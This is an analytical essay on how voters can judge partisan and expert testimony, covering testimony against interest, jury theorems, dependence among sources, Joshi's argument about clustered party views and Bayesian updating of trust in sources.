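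Millar's argument holds up best when believing a falsehood would directly hurt the speaker's own supporters. If Fauci had hidden evidence that the vaccines were dangerous, the people most likely to trust him would have been the first to suffer. A supporter who wrongly believes a bill will create death panels loses very little, since all he is likely to do is vote or complain. So voters can rely more on public statements about what is safe to eat, drink or inject than on those about the effects of a bill.

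Distrust can also make speakers less candid. Fuerstein argues that when industry-funded researchers exploit every doubt that climate scientists admit, the scientists learn to present a united front and say less about their doubts. Conservatives who then notice that the scientists sound guarded may become more suspicious. This is a reason to expect experts in a bitter dispute to overstate their confidence somewhat, but not to expect them to say the opposite of what they believe.

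### Testimony against interest

Suppose the opposing expert says the vaccine is dangerous, although this embarrasses her own side. In the model, she will say this only if she is being honest and believes it. The probability that she says it is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 if the claim is true and 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 19. A hearer who initially gave the claim a probability of 0.5 should raise it to 0.95.

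The honesty term of 0.6 appears in both probabilities and cancels. The ratio would still be 19 if she were honest only one time in ten, although she would then make such admissions much less often. A hearer who thinks that the other side's experts are nearly all liars therefore has as much reason as anyone to believe them when they admit something awkward. A newspaper's surprising endorsement is more persuasive than a predictable one for the same reason, but here the size of the effect depends on the speaker's competence. If the friendly pundit says something that embarrasses his own side, the ratio is only 1.86, hardly more than the 1.65 for a convenient remark, because he doesn't know much even when he is clearly sincere.

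Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman discussed in *Bad Beliefs*, lost his party's backing and his seat after he endorsed climate science. He gained nothing obvious by it, so conservatives can be confident that he meant it. Inglis is not a climate scientist, but he credited his change of mind partly to visits to American bases in the Antarctic, where scientists showed him their evidence. He therefore relays the scientists' testimony to conservatives, who can accept his goodwill more easily than theirs.

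Levy thinks that partisans who defend the other party's policy can persuade both parties for different reasons. Discussing Berinsky's finding about Republicans who defend a Democratic policy, Levy suggests that conservatives believed these speakers because they shared an ideology, while liberals believed them because they knew the speakers would have preferred to say something else.

Hearers have to be sure that the remark really is against the speaker's interest. In February 2016 Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, called Donald Trump a "kook" who was unfit for office. Graham had himself run for the Republican nomination, so he had a motive for attacking a competitor, which makes the remark a weaker admission than it looks. By November 2017 he was complaining that the media portrayed Trump as a kook. A politician who criticises his party may also be trying to win over centrist voters or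 please a faction. The ratio of 19 applies only if the speaker would have been better off overall saying the opposite.

### Discernment

Millar thinks that the people who believed Carlson were neither gullible nor lazy. They filtered what they heard, and someone with good reason to trust a source doesn't have to do further research. But they lacked a virtue he calls discernment, which means trusting the right sources, on the right topics, to the right extent. Some people fall short of it by refusing to believe anyone outside their party, however well qualified. Others wrongly treat party membership as a sign of competence in complex scientific questions.

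In the model, a discerning hearer estimates *c* and *b* separately, and does so for each topic. Sperber and colleagues point out that this takes effort, and that people often rely on a general impression of a person instead. In an experiment they describe, participants saw photographs of faces for a tenth of a second and judged how trustworthy each person was. Their judgments largely agreed with those of people who had unlimited time. A party label prompts the same kind of quick general judgment, which is harmless when choosing dinner guests but can be dangerous when deciding whether to vaccinate a child.

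Besides the label, voters can judge a speaker's honesty by how he argues, as Fuerstein suggests. Speakers who want the truth tend to answer objections, admit their weak assumptions, and cite authorities whom competent people outside their camp accept. Biased speakers repeat themselves and cite only their allies. An opponent who does well by these standards deserves a higher *b* than his party membership suggests, and an ally who does badly deserves a lower one. A fluent speaker can fake some of this, and a voter who knows little about vaccines may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

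Fuerstein's solution is to rely on other people who can tell when a speaker is wrong or lying. Scientists have to give their reasons to reviewers and rivals who are trained to find mistakes and who face criticism themselves. A speaker in that position has a reason to be honest even if he doesn't like his audience, because he is likely to lose his reputation if he lies. Carlson's viewers could have asked who would catch Fauci or Carlson if either misstated the evidence about the vaccines.

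## Counting how many independent voices each side has

A voter usually hears from many people on each side, including relatives, commentators and politicians, and on a disputed question most of the people on her own side tell her the same thing. If each of them deserves a little trust, together they might deserve a great deal, depending on how many worked out the answer for themselves.

### What many independent judges can do

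The argument for counting how many people hold each view goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who published the first jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. Its members are competent, meaning that each is more likely to be right than wrong. They are also independent, meaning that once you know which answer is true, learning how one member voted tells you nothing about how another did. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches certainty.

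The effect is large even when the members are mediocre. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98%.

Likelihood ratios give the same result. If someone is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their report has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The ratios of independent reports multiply, so ten such people who all assert a claim multiply its odds by about 58, and a hearer who began at 0.5 should rise to 0.98. Each person who denies the claim cancels one who asserts it, so only the margin matters, and 55 voices against 45 change the odds as much as ten against none.

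Elga uses this reasoning to answer the worry about someone with 99 peers. He accepts that their judgment should far outweigh hers if they all disagree with her. If 99 people got one answer to an arithmetic problem and you got another, you would quickly conclude that the mistake was yours. He adds that this is easier to accept in politics, where the people you count as peers are fairly rare and mostly agree with you.

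But that creates the opposite problem. If a partisan's peers mostly agree with her, the same arithmetic could make her almost certain of whatever her side believes. With a ratio of 1.5 each, 99 allies against one dissenter would put the odds at more than a hundred million billion to one, and nobody should be that sure about the minimum wage. Elga notes that his view would have to allow for how independently the peers reached their conclusions, and political allies seldom do so very independently.

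### Why large groups can still be wrong

Even people who never speak to one another can make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors, and members of many expert panels, usually do share their evidence. Suppose a guilty defendant is a good actor. Every juror watches the same performance, so adding jurors makes the majority more likely to acquit him wrongly. If the evidence in such trials is misleading one time in ten, even a million jurors who interpret it perfectly will be right only nine times in ten.

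In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that Condorcet's two assumptions are in tension. To treat the jurors' votes as independent, you have to hold fixed everything that influences all of them, including how misleading the evidence is. But if the evidence is misleading, you can no longer assume that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong.

Even a little imitation can make a large group's majority no more accurate than its leader. Suppose the leader and the members who think for themselves are each right 60% of the time, and a fifth of the group copies the leader. When the leader is wrong, only 60% of the other four fifths, or 48% of the whole group, vote for the right answer. The majority of a very large group will then always side with the leader, so it will be right only 60% of the time. With these accuracies, this happens whenever more than a sixth of the group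 copies the leader.

### When a second believer is extra evidence

Philosophers on both sides of the argument about disagreement accept that copied opinions don't count separately. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* quotes Elga calling this "completely uncontroversial" and Kelly warning that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". In Barnett's example, you can't solve a problem on a logic exam, so you look at your neighbours' answers. Beth and Chad have one answer, Anna has the other, and all three are equally good at logic. Two against one favours Beth and Chad's answer, but if you saw Chad copy from Beth, it seems to be one against one.

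The philosopher Jennifer Lackey disagrees. Christensen and Lackey (2013), in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays, say she challenges many philosophers' assumption that disagreement from several peers counts for more than disagreement from one only if the peers' beliefs are independent. As Barnett reports her argument, Chad's agreement adds some support for Beth's answer even though he got it from her. He may have checked her working before he copied it, in which case her answer has passed a check that Anna's hasn't. Or he may only have satisfied himself that Beth is good at logic, which gives anyone who was unsure about her a little more reason to trust her.

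Lackey agrees that Chad adds nothing if he copied blindly. But she thinks this is because a person who would copy any answer, however silly, is too irrational to be Beth's peer. If so, no rule about dependence is needed.

Barnett accepts Lackey's conclusion about the careful copier but not her explanation of the blind one. Someone who always copies Beth is exactly as accurate as Beth, so philosophers who define peers by their accuracy can't dismiss him as an inferior. Barnett also describes a case in which nobody copies or reasons badly. Two methods of telling a chicken's sex are each 90% reliable. Dawn uses one and judges that a certain chicken is female. Millions of people use the other and judge that it is male. If nobody ever misapplies either method, an onlooker should be 50% confident that the chicken is male, because the millions of matching judgments count as only one result from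 one method.

Barnett's test is whether you could have predicted the agreement in advance. If you were certain that Chad would end up with Beth's answer, his agreement adds nothing. But independent judges can also be likely to agree, because both are often right. Two people who never meet and are each right five times in six will agree on about 72% of yes-or-no questions. So the useful comparison is between how likely Chad was to agree with Beth if she was right and how likely he was to agree if she was wrong. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio of Chad's agreement. The table assumes that Beth is right five times in six, which makes you 83% confident in her answer before you see Chad's.

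| How Chad forms his opinion | Chance he agrees if Beth is right | Chance he agrees if Beth is wrong | Ratio of his agreement | Confidence in the shared answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies blindly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Copies, but catches half of her mistakes | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Works alone and is as reliable as she is | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Is as reliable as she is but never makes the same mistake | 4/5 | 0 | No limit | 1 |

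The last row comes from Barnett's case of two contrarians who disagree as often as their reliability allows. The pure case is unrealistic, but people whose strengths lie in different areas come close to it, and their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two ordinary independent judges.

Lackey's point about vetting also holds, with a qualification. If Chad judged Beth reliable and then fell ill and missed the exam, you would have just as much reason to trust her answer as if he had turned up and copied it. So the evidence is his judgment that she is reliable, which is only as good as his reasons for it. If a thousand people believe a politician, that is some evidence of his reliability if they have compared his past claims with the facts, but not if they believe him because he belongs to their party.

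*When experts disagree* (2006) denies that Goldman's rule about copied opinions is true in general, and draws consequences for rumours. Goldman uses the rule to warn novices against choosing between experts by counting how many are on each side. Repetition of a rumour may well count for something, since some people won't pass on a story they know to be false. How much it counts depends on what the tellers know. A rumour that a local shop has closed, passed along by people who walk past it every day, has survived many checks. A rumour about what a vaccine does to the immune system may travel through thousands of people without reaching anyone who can tell whether it is true.

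### A hundred allies and five dissenters

Suppose the voter starts with a credence of 0.5 that the combined vaccine is more dangerous than three separate ones, and gives every voice a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If ten people told her it was more dangerous, and each had looked into the matter separately, she should rise to 0.98. If all ten were repeating the president, she should rise only to 0.60, the same as if she had heard only his remark.

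Now suppose a hundred people on her side repeat the president's remark, while five people who each looked into it separately tell her that the combined vaccine is no more dangerous. Together, the hundred multiply her odds by 1.5, and the five divide them by about 7.6. Her probability that the combined vaccine is more dangerous ends up at about 0.165. If she had treated all 105 people as independent voices, the margin of 95 in favour would have made her practically certain of something false.

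A few independent allies would change her credence more than any number of extra repeaters. If three of the hundred had looked into the question themselves and agreed with the president, her credence would be 0.40. A better original source would also raise it. If the hundred were all repeating someone who deserved a ratio of 10, her credence would be 0.57, although the other 99 would still add nothing. The president's remark deserves a much lower ratio, since he has no medical training and was defending his own order.

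The same arithmetic applies to Democrats. If forty of a Democrat's friends share the same article about the minimum wage, that counts as one independent voice.

### Each side thinks the other is the herd

Partisans may agree that copied opinions count for less but disagree about who is copying. Young, Madsen and De-Wit (2025), in *Belief polarization can be caused by disagreements over source independence*, argue that this disagreement could drive people apart even if they weigh evidence without bias. They use a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. As Young and colleagues described it in 2024, three sources make the same claim. A reliable source reports the truth, and an unreliable one guesses. Each source has its own reliability if the group is independent, but all three share the same reliability if it is dependent.

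With every probability set at 0.5, three independent sources multiply the odds of their claim by 27, and three dependent ones multiply them by 9. The second figure is still large because unreliable sources in this network guess separately, so agreement suggests that the sources weren't guessing. Partisans who repeat a mistaken line all make the same mistake, so their agreement should raise the odds much less.

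The network also gives hearers a reason to doubt that their opponents think independently. Dependent groups are more likely than independent ones to agree on something false, so a group that unanimously asserts something you find implausible looks more dependent. With the same settings, a hearer who gave the claim a probability of 0.1 should become 67% confident that the group is dependent, compared with 57% for a hearer who gave it 0.9. Over many issues, both Republicans and Democrats will conclude that the other party's supporters think alike.

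Young and colleagues tested the main prediction in their pre-registered experiment with the fictional politician and the two trios of commentators. A trio with varied backgrounds, ideologies and sources of information moved the 351 participants about 9 points out of 100 towards its view, while a trio whose members were alike moved them about 4. People who disagreed about which trio was more independent would therefore have polarized.

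However, every participant saw both arrangements, so the experiment did not compare two camps with lasting beliefs. A pilot study with 39 people, which used policies instead of scandals, found weaker effects, and one of the two expected shifts was too small to distinguish from chance.

In their 2025 paper, Young and colleagues asked real partisans how independent each party's supporters were. They surveyed 507 people in Britain, then 300 in the United States as a pre-registered replication. Labour and Conservative supporters, and Republicans and Democrats, rated their own side as more independent. The difference averaged 0.87 standard deviations in Britain and 0.82 in the United States, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. People who saw a wider gap in independence between the parties also had more polarized beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for how partisan they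 were and how much they disliked the other party.

This makes it plausible that views about independence drive some polarization, but the causation could easily run the other way. The researchers' own network predicts that people with extreme opinions will find their opponents' claims implausible and therefore conclude that those opponents aren't independent. Surveys taken at one moment can't separate the two effects.

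Republicans and Democrats who each think their own party's supporters are more independent can't both be right, and if the two groups are about equally independent, both are wrong. Both could make this mistake because people see more variety in those they know well. A Republican knows other Republicans personally and has heard them argue about tariffs and foreign wars, but knows most Democrats only through slogans and clips.

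A partisan who considers her opponents a herd because they keep asserting things she thinks are false is also relying on the opinions in dispute. The network doesn't count her doubts twice, because it updates her beliefs about the claim and the group together. Someone reasoning informally probably will count them twice, so she needs reasons for that judgment that don't depend on the dispute.

People notice some kinds of dependence between sources when it is visible. Reviewing earlier experiments, Young and colleagues (2024) report that participants gave less weight to biologists and economists who had attended the same school and shared a school of thought, and to restaurant critics who shared information and intentions. Participants were also less persuaded by an air crash report when its author had first read another investigator's report. But two other studies of sources who pass claims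 to one another found that this dependence mostly had no effect. At least in those experiments, people often gave copied testimony too much credit, which is worrying because copying is so common among partisans.

### How to check for independence

The simplest check is to trace a claim to its origin. The voter can ask her brother-in-law, the neighbour and the radio host where they heard that the combined vaccine is dangerous. If they all name the president's remark, or a programme that reported it, they count as one voice, even if they have never spoken to one another. Like the people judging the chicken, two strangers in different states can reach the same mistaken view for the same reason.

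She should ask the same about the doctors who disagree with him. Many of them have read the same summaries and not examined the data, so ten thousand doctors are not ten thousand independent judges. Their having learned from the same textbooks matters only if the textbooks would lead them all to the same answer when it was false. Researchers in several countries have studied the combined vaccine using different children's records, so a mistake in one set would not carry over to the others. The number of separate studies is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of doctors who accept them, and there are many such studies.

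People can also say the same thing because they gain by saying it. A spokesman who would praise any budget his party produced has a ratio of 1, and the ratios of a hundred such spokesmen still multiply to 1. Listeners seem to partly understand this. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* found in two studies that political sources were more persuasive when their claims went against their own leaning. For a group, the test is whether people with opposed motives have reached the same conclusion. A teachers' union and a taxpayers' association that agree a school budget is wasteful are less likely to have made the same mistake than two taxpayers' associations that agree.

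Dissent inside a group is also informative. Ten independent people who are each right 60% of the time will all agree on a yes-or-no question only about 0.6% of the time. So if the voter's ten friends are unanimous, they are probably either copying or answering an easy question, and if the question is hard, she should suspect copying. The size of a majority can also be informative. In the large group where a fifth of the members copied their leader, 68% would side with him when he was right and 52% when he was wrong. Someone who knew how common the copying was could tell from a bare majority that the leader was wrong.

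Disagreement is harder to detect in groups that punish it. A Republican congressman who expects to lose his seat if he contradicts the president may keep quiet, and so may a Democrat whose colleagues would shun her for disagreeing with them. Their silence looks like agreement from outside, so hearers should give less weight to unanimity in such groups. What members say in private or after they retire is often better evidence.

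The voter can apply Barnett's test to each new bill by writing down what she expects each of her friends to think of it before they speak, then checking how often she was right. If she can predict all of their views from the party's position, even on unrelated bills, she learns very little about any of the bills from their agreement with the party. She should try the same exercise with a few opponents she knows well, since they may be harder to predict than she expects.

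## Asking whether one side could be right about everything

A voter who can predict all her friends' opinions from their party's positions may find that she can predict her own the same way. Joshi argues in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020) that this should make her less confident in those opinions, even if she has an argument for each.

Joshi's examples are nine claims from American politics, about abortion, carbon taxes, illegal immigration, same-sex marriage, the minimum wage, gun control, affirmative action, policing and business regulation. He thinks many of them are orthogonal, meaning that a position on one doesn't commit you to a position on another. In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden objects that this definition is too loose. Supporting public health care doesn't commit you to supporting publicly funded schools, but the two views plainly go together. A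 better test is whether settling one question would give you any reason to change your mind about the other, leaving aside who believes what. If it wouldn't, the questions are unlinked. Learning how many jobs a higher minimum wage would cost, for instance, gives you no reason to change your mind about abortion.

People's answers are still correlated. Joshi reports that Simon Cullen surveyed 406 people online about the nine claims. Those who thought illegal immigration was a serious problem tended to oppose gun control (a correlation of 0.39), and those who wanted a higher minimum wage tended to think that the police unfairly target African Americans (0.44). For comparison, the correlation between the height and weight of male college students is about 0.4.

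Many people hold a mixture of views. Pew Research Center (2026) sorted Americans into nine groups by their values, several of which include sizable shares of both Republicans and Democrats. Nawaz, Loffman and Schmitz report in *Survey reveals political and cultural factions shaping the midterms* that only a minority of Americans are fully committed to either party. Joshi's argument applies to people who confidently hold most of a party's views, and these may often be the people who feel best informed. He cites research by Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban, who found that religious and economic opinions line up much more closely among the fifth of white Americans with the most human capital (roughly, education and skills).

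### Why two clusters are harder to explain than one

Suppose physicists and members of the public take a hard physics exam with yes-or-no questions on unrelated topics. Most of the physicists would answer correctly, so their answers would match. Everyone else would guess, and their mistakes would follow no pattern. Joshi points out that the exam would produce one cluster of people with matching answers, whereas American politics has two. If Democrats are right about every disputed question, Republicans have chosen the false answer every time, which ignorance alone wouldn't explain. Republicans would have to be anti-reliable, like the instrument that reads "hot" when it is cold.

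A single mistake can make someone anti-reliable about linked questions. An engineer who has the wrong figure for the moon's gravity will get one calculation after another wrong. If libertarianism is false, a libertarian will be wrong about public spending on health care, housing and unemployment insurance. Ann could explain Beth's errors about souls and rights in the same way. But it is hard to think of a single mistake that would lead someone to the wrong answers on abortion, carbon taxes and the minimum wage. Joshi doesn't rule this out, but he finds it more plausible that neither side is right about everything. He thinks a partisan who disagrees has to explain how her opponents went wrong so consistently.

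A made-up example shows how much a confident partisan has to believe. Suppose the parties take opposite sides on eight unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a given side has the same chance of being right on each one.

| Chance of being right on each question | Chance of being right on all eight | Chance of being wrong on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 256 | 1 in 256 |
| 70% | 6% | About 1 in 15,000 |
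| 90% | 43% | 1 in 100 million |

A voter who thinks her party is 70% likely to be right on each of eight questions should expect it to be wrong on two or three of them. To be 90% sure that it is right on all eight, she would have to be almost 99% sure of each answer. Joshi accepts that a partisan who thinks her opponents do only slightly worse than chance has little reason to change her mind.

Hedden objects that the calculation covers only the questions on which the parties disagree. Republicans and Democrats also agree on many things, such as that interracial marriage should be legal, which nobody counts as political questions any more. A party could therefore be wrong in most disputes and still have decent judgment. Suppose one party answers 90% of all questions correctly and the other 70%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34% of questions, and the less accurate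 party will be right in only about 21% of those disputes.

This answers the charge that a partisan must think her opponents are somehow drawn to falsehood. But it doesn't justify much confidence in her side's whole set of views, because even the more reliable party would have only a 16% chance of being right in all eight disputes. If both parties were right about 70% of all questions, each would have a 50% chance of being right in any one dispute and a 1 in 256 chance of being right in all eight. So the partisan still needs a reason to think her side is much more reliable.

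### Whether something ties the issues together

The calculations would change if a shared principle connected the eight questions. Liberals may care more than conservatives about helping the worst-off, and that could explain their views on the minimum wage, immigration and affirmative action. Joshi replies that this principle doesn't settle any of the three issues without further beliefs about separate matters of fact. Someone who cares most about the poorest might oppose a higher minimum wage because she thinks it would cost them jobs, and oppose affirmative action because she thinks it harms the students it is meant to help. She might also want the United States to favour legal immigrants from Ethiopia over illegal ones from Mexico, which is much richer. Joshi doesn't claim that she would be right. He thinks small government is no better as a shared principle for conservatives, because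 many of them want to spend more on border security.

Joshi concedes that religion may link abortion and same-sex marriage. A secular liberal could then blame one religious error for conservatives' views on both, and would have to doubt herself only on the remaining questions. But she can't explain every disagreement this way, because she would have to explain why her opponents are wrong about each new principle. Shared principles still make the problem smaller. If the eight questions rested on three principles, a side with a 70% chance of being right about each principle would have a 34% chance of being right about all three, compared with 6% if the eight questions were independent. If everything followed from one principle, as it may for a Marxist or a libertarian, Joshi's argument wouldn't apply at all.

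Other writers disagree about how much of each side's views one principle can explain. Slow Boring's *A history (and defense) of left vs right* defends a single left-right axis as a useful simplification, partly because the right emphasises a God-given hierarchy and the left doesn't. On that view, support for cheap insulin and support for legal abortion belong together, though zoning reform fits neither side neatly. Lewis (2020) argues in *Our Big Fight Over Nothing* that people join a political tribe first and then adopt its positions. He points out that within about a decade, self-described conservatives went from strongly supporting free trade to strongly opposing it, and from favouring foreign intervention to rejecting it. *The fiction at the heart of America's political divide* (2026) recounts the explanation that Christian traditionalists and libertarian businessmen happened to form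 an alliance inside the Republican Party in the mid-twentieth century, so that opposition to abortion and support for tax cuts came to seem like parts of one philosophy. But it also concludes that people who see only arbitrary alliances go too far.

The reversals Lewis describes are good evidence against a single principle that explains all of a side's positions, since conservatives' deepest principles presumably didn't reverse at the same time. The reversals are compatible with links between a few issues, like the one between abortion and same-sex marriage.

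### Whether one side has better judgment

A partisan might say people on her side are more intelligent. Joshi answers that a lack of intelligence should produce random errors, not consistent ones, and that neither side is clearly more intelligent. He cites evidence that people with greater cognitive ability tend to be more liberal on social questions and more conservative on economic ones.

She might say instead that her opponents distrust experts, which could explain errors on many subjects. Joshi thinks this explanation is too simple. Conservatives have grown sceptical of climate scientists, but on economic policy they have often been closer to economists than liberals have. Some conservatives have turned against free trade, which weakens that example, so the party that listens to economists may change from one decade to the next. A Democrat can fairly say that her side is right about the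 combined vaccine and about whether humans are warming the planet, because the scientific evidence on both is overwhelming, but that evidence has no bearing on gun control.

Recent studies also give neither side much reason to claim that it reasons better. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2026) covers two American studies of how much people change their beliefs in response to evidence, with 6,181 participants in total. Conservatives were more rigid than liberals, but the difference was so small that a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal only about 51% of the time. *American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues* found in two samples of Americans that liberals and conservatives responded similarly when they learned where a party or its leader stood on an issue.

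The reply Joshi finds most promising draws on the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. According to Haidt, liberals respond mainly to harm and unfairness, while conservatives also respond strongly to loyalty, authority and sanctity. A liberal could argue that these extra concerns mislead conservatives on just the questions where the parties differ, and a conservative could argue that liberals are missing something important. Either might be right, but each would need to defend their view of morality without relying on their party's positions. Joshi also suspects that Haidt's questionnaire exaggerates the difference. It counts people who value chastity as sensitive to sanctity, for example, but liberals may feel something similar about wasting food or damaging the environment.

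### Whether opponents just have bad information

The studies of rigidity compare how people handle evidence, but don't measure how good that evidence is. In *Interthematic Polarization*, Dellsén thinks bad evidence often explains false beliefs better than bad reasoning does. He argues that anyone who is wrong about one topic has either reasoned badly or relied on misleading evidence, and that either makes them at least slightly more likely to be wrong about another. Someone with misleading evidence about climate change may well have got it from a source that also covers vaccines. So it can be rational to trust people less on one question because they disagree with you about an unrelated one.

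Dellsén uses this to answer Joshi. If a party's supporters get their news from unreliable sources, they can be wrong about many unlinked questions without having any unusual psychological fault. He adds that we can trust a source without thinking it is always right, as with the paediatrician who was right about 95 questions in a hundred. So a partisan can rely on her side for each answer and still expect some of the answers to be false.

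That is a good defence of moderate trust, but a partisan can't use it to work out which side has the bad information. Dellsén's reasoning assumes that she is right about the first topic, and her opponent can assume the same about himself. The reasoning works best when something other than party opinion has settled the first question. For example, a man who discovers that his favourite programme misled him about the measles vaccine has reason to doubt what it says about immigration.

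### Whether belonging to a cluster is good news

Hedden goes further than Dellsén and argues that someone who finds herself in one of two clusters should become more confident that she is right about everything. Suppose many people think for themselves about ten unlinked questions, and each is right 60% of the time. Each person has a 0.6% chance of getting all ten right. But the completely correct set of answers will be more common than any other set, so a cluster will form around the truth. Suppose the other cluster consists of people who copied an opinion leader. If you can't tell which cluster is yours, the chance that you are right about everything is about 50%.

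But in the two-cluster case, your answers to the disputed questions are either all right or all wrong, and Hedden accepts that your confidence in each should fall from 60% to about 50%. The cluster around the truth is also very small, since only 0.6% of independent thinkers would hold the fully correct set of answers and 0.4% would hold each set with exactly one mistake. If a tenth of a country gave the same ten answers, most of them would almost certainly be copying others. Hedden allows that neither main party may be the cluster around the truth.

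He also says that evidence can break the tie, including direct evidence about the issues and evidence about how you formed your views. In his model, if you realise that you copied a leader and there is only one other cluster, you should become nearly certain that the other cluster is right. A sensible Republican would not become a Democrat on those grounds, because with real parties, she has no assurance that either group thinks for itself.

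### How this differs from disagreement between peers

Joshi's problem would remain even if no opponent were your peer, because he doesn't assume that the two sides have equal ability or the same information. He expects liberals and conservatives to have different information, since they have different friends and follow different news. Elga's point about linked questions may let Ann discount Beth's opinion, but Ann would still have to explain why millions of people share Beth's views on unrelated questions, and millions of others share Ann's. The most natural explanation is that people absorb the views around them, and that applies to Ann too.

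Joshi argues that the pattern matters even if she has judged the evidence correctly on each question. In Joshi's imaginary experiment, participants read statistics about pet therapy and then learn that most of those whom the experimenters had primed in a certain way came to believe that it works, while most of the others came to believe that it doesn't. Nobody learns which group they were in. A participant who believes that pet therapy works should become less confident, even if the statistics do support that belief, and insisting that they are compelling would not help.

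### How a partisan should moderate

Joshi says the partisan can become less confident in her views, adopt some of her opponents' views, or hold less extreme versions of her own. He advises her to look for the best evidence and arguments for the other side rather than switch sides on four issues just to achieve a mixture, which would be no better than choosing her opinions by reading tea leaves. If Abby has read only about the harm a higher minimum wage can do, for example, she should read research that disputes it, which may give her good reasons to change her mind.

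Joshi's advice about less extreme views needs more care. He gives the example of favouring a minimum wage of $12 rather than $15. But $12 is not more likely to be the best figure just because it is lower, and a voter could also moderate by still favouring $15 with less confidence. Joshi adds that his argument concerns only what it is rational to believe, and that party loyalty may have practical benefits, such as solidarity and motivation.

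Moderating is also harder when the other side won't do the same. Joshi (2025), in *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation*, considers fellow citizens who refuse to moderate how they gather evidence, and concludes that no response to them is fully satisfying.

### Testing an ally's agreement

The voter can use the difference between linked and unlinked questions to judge her allies. Suppose she has thought hard about employment, and a friend agrees with her about overtime rules, payroll taxes and how firms respond to higher wages. These questions are linked, so the friend probably understands the subject much as she does. If her own understanding is sound, she has a reason to trust the friend about the minimum wage.

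If the friend also agrees with her about guns, abortion, policing and carbon taxes, she should wonder where they both got their views. Even van Doorn, who defends much partisan trust, thinks the simplest explanation for such clusters of opinions is that people take their positions, directly or indirectly, from politicians on their side.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nine in ten of her friends think for themselves and, like her, are right 70% of the time, while one in ten repeats the party line on everything. If she happens to hold the party's position on all eight unlinked questions, an independent friend has only about a 1.3% chance of agreeing with her on every one. A friend who does agree on all eight is therefore about 90% likely to be repeating the party line. A friend who differs from the party on two of them isn't repeating the party line, so their agreement on the other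 six is better evidence than agreement on all eight.

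## Learning from experience which sources to trust

So far the voter has judged her friends by comparing their opinions with the party's. If she knows them for years, she can also find out how often they are right. This is easy on some subjects. If a doctor says that a baby will have a mild fever for two days after a vaccination, the parents can see within days whether the doctor was right. People in every party trust their own doctor most, which may be partly because they have seen small predictions like this confirmed.

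*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compares this method, outcome-based updating, with expectation-based updating, in which you judge a source by how well its reports fit what you already believe. Voters mostly have to rely on their expectations, because political questions seldom get a clear answer. If a state raises its minimum wage and then loses 5,000 jobs, nobody can observe how many it would have lost anyway. Up to a point, it is correct to trust people because they agree with you, though it sounds closed-minded.

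### Judging a source by whether you agree with it

Suppose the voter hears a radio host for the first time. She thinks it equally likely that he is always right and that he asserts claims at random, as if by tossing a coin. He then asserts something to which she gave a credence of 0.1. If he is always right, he would assert it only if it were true, so she should have expected the assertion with probability 0.1. If he is a random asserter, she should have expected it with probability 0.5. Her trust in him, meaning her credence that he is always right, should fall from 0.5 to

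(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.17

If her credence in the claim had been 0.9 instead, the same calculation would raise her trust to 0.64. She takes the host's testimony into account in both cases. Even when her trust falls to 0.17, her credence in the unlikely claim rises from 0.1 to 0.25, because the host may still be right.

Hearing a claim to which she gave a probability of exactly 0.5 should leave her trust unchanged, since both kinds of host would assert it half the time. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) tests this in an experiment. Participants gave estimates that they thought were equally likely to be too high or too low, and sources then told them that an estimate was too high or too low. Either message should have taught them nothing about the source. On topics such as immigration, crime and climate change, participants still judged the sources partly by whether the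 message suited their politics, so accuracy was not their only motive.

The calculation also depends on what an unreliable source would have said. Henderson and Gebharter show that the hearer's odds on the source being reliable change by a factor of *h*/*a*, where *h* is her credence in the claim and *a* is the probability that an unreliable source would assert it. For the coin-tossing host, *a* is 0.5. A party spokesman asserts the party line nearly every time, so his *a* might be 0.9. If he asserts a part of the line in which the voter's credence is already 0.9, the factor is 1 and her trust in him should not rise. Partisans probably often get this wrong, because an ally who repeats the line seems to keep being right.

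Small differences of opinion add up quickly. Suppose the host asserts ten unrelated claims, and neither the voter nor another listener has checked any of them. If the voter gave each claim a probability of 0.7, her trust in the host should rise from 0.5 to about 0.97. If the other listener gave each claim 0.3, his trust should fall below 0.01.

Their new levels of trust then carry over to subjects on which they had no disagreement. After a single claim, the two listeners' trust in the host is 0.64 and 0.17. If he then makes a claim about a foreign election to which both assign a probability of 0.5, the first should move to 0.82 and the second only to 0.58.

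People do revise their trust like this. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 131 people, mostly from the mailing lists of a Swedish university, to rate various speakers' reliability from 0 to 10 before and after hearing them make a claim. In one item, a man recommended either plenty of fluids or valium for a severe cough. Ratings rose by 0.45 points on average after an expected claim and fell by 1.12 after an unexpected one. A second experiment, with 79 people recruited online, found a similar rise of 0.51, but the fall was only 0.2, too small to distinguish from no change. So there is better evidence that expected claims raise trust than that unexpected ones lower it, at least for harmless claims from invented strangers.

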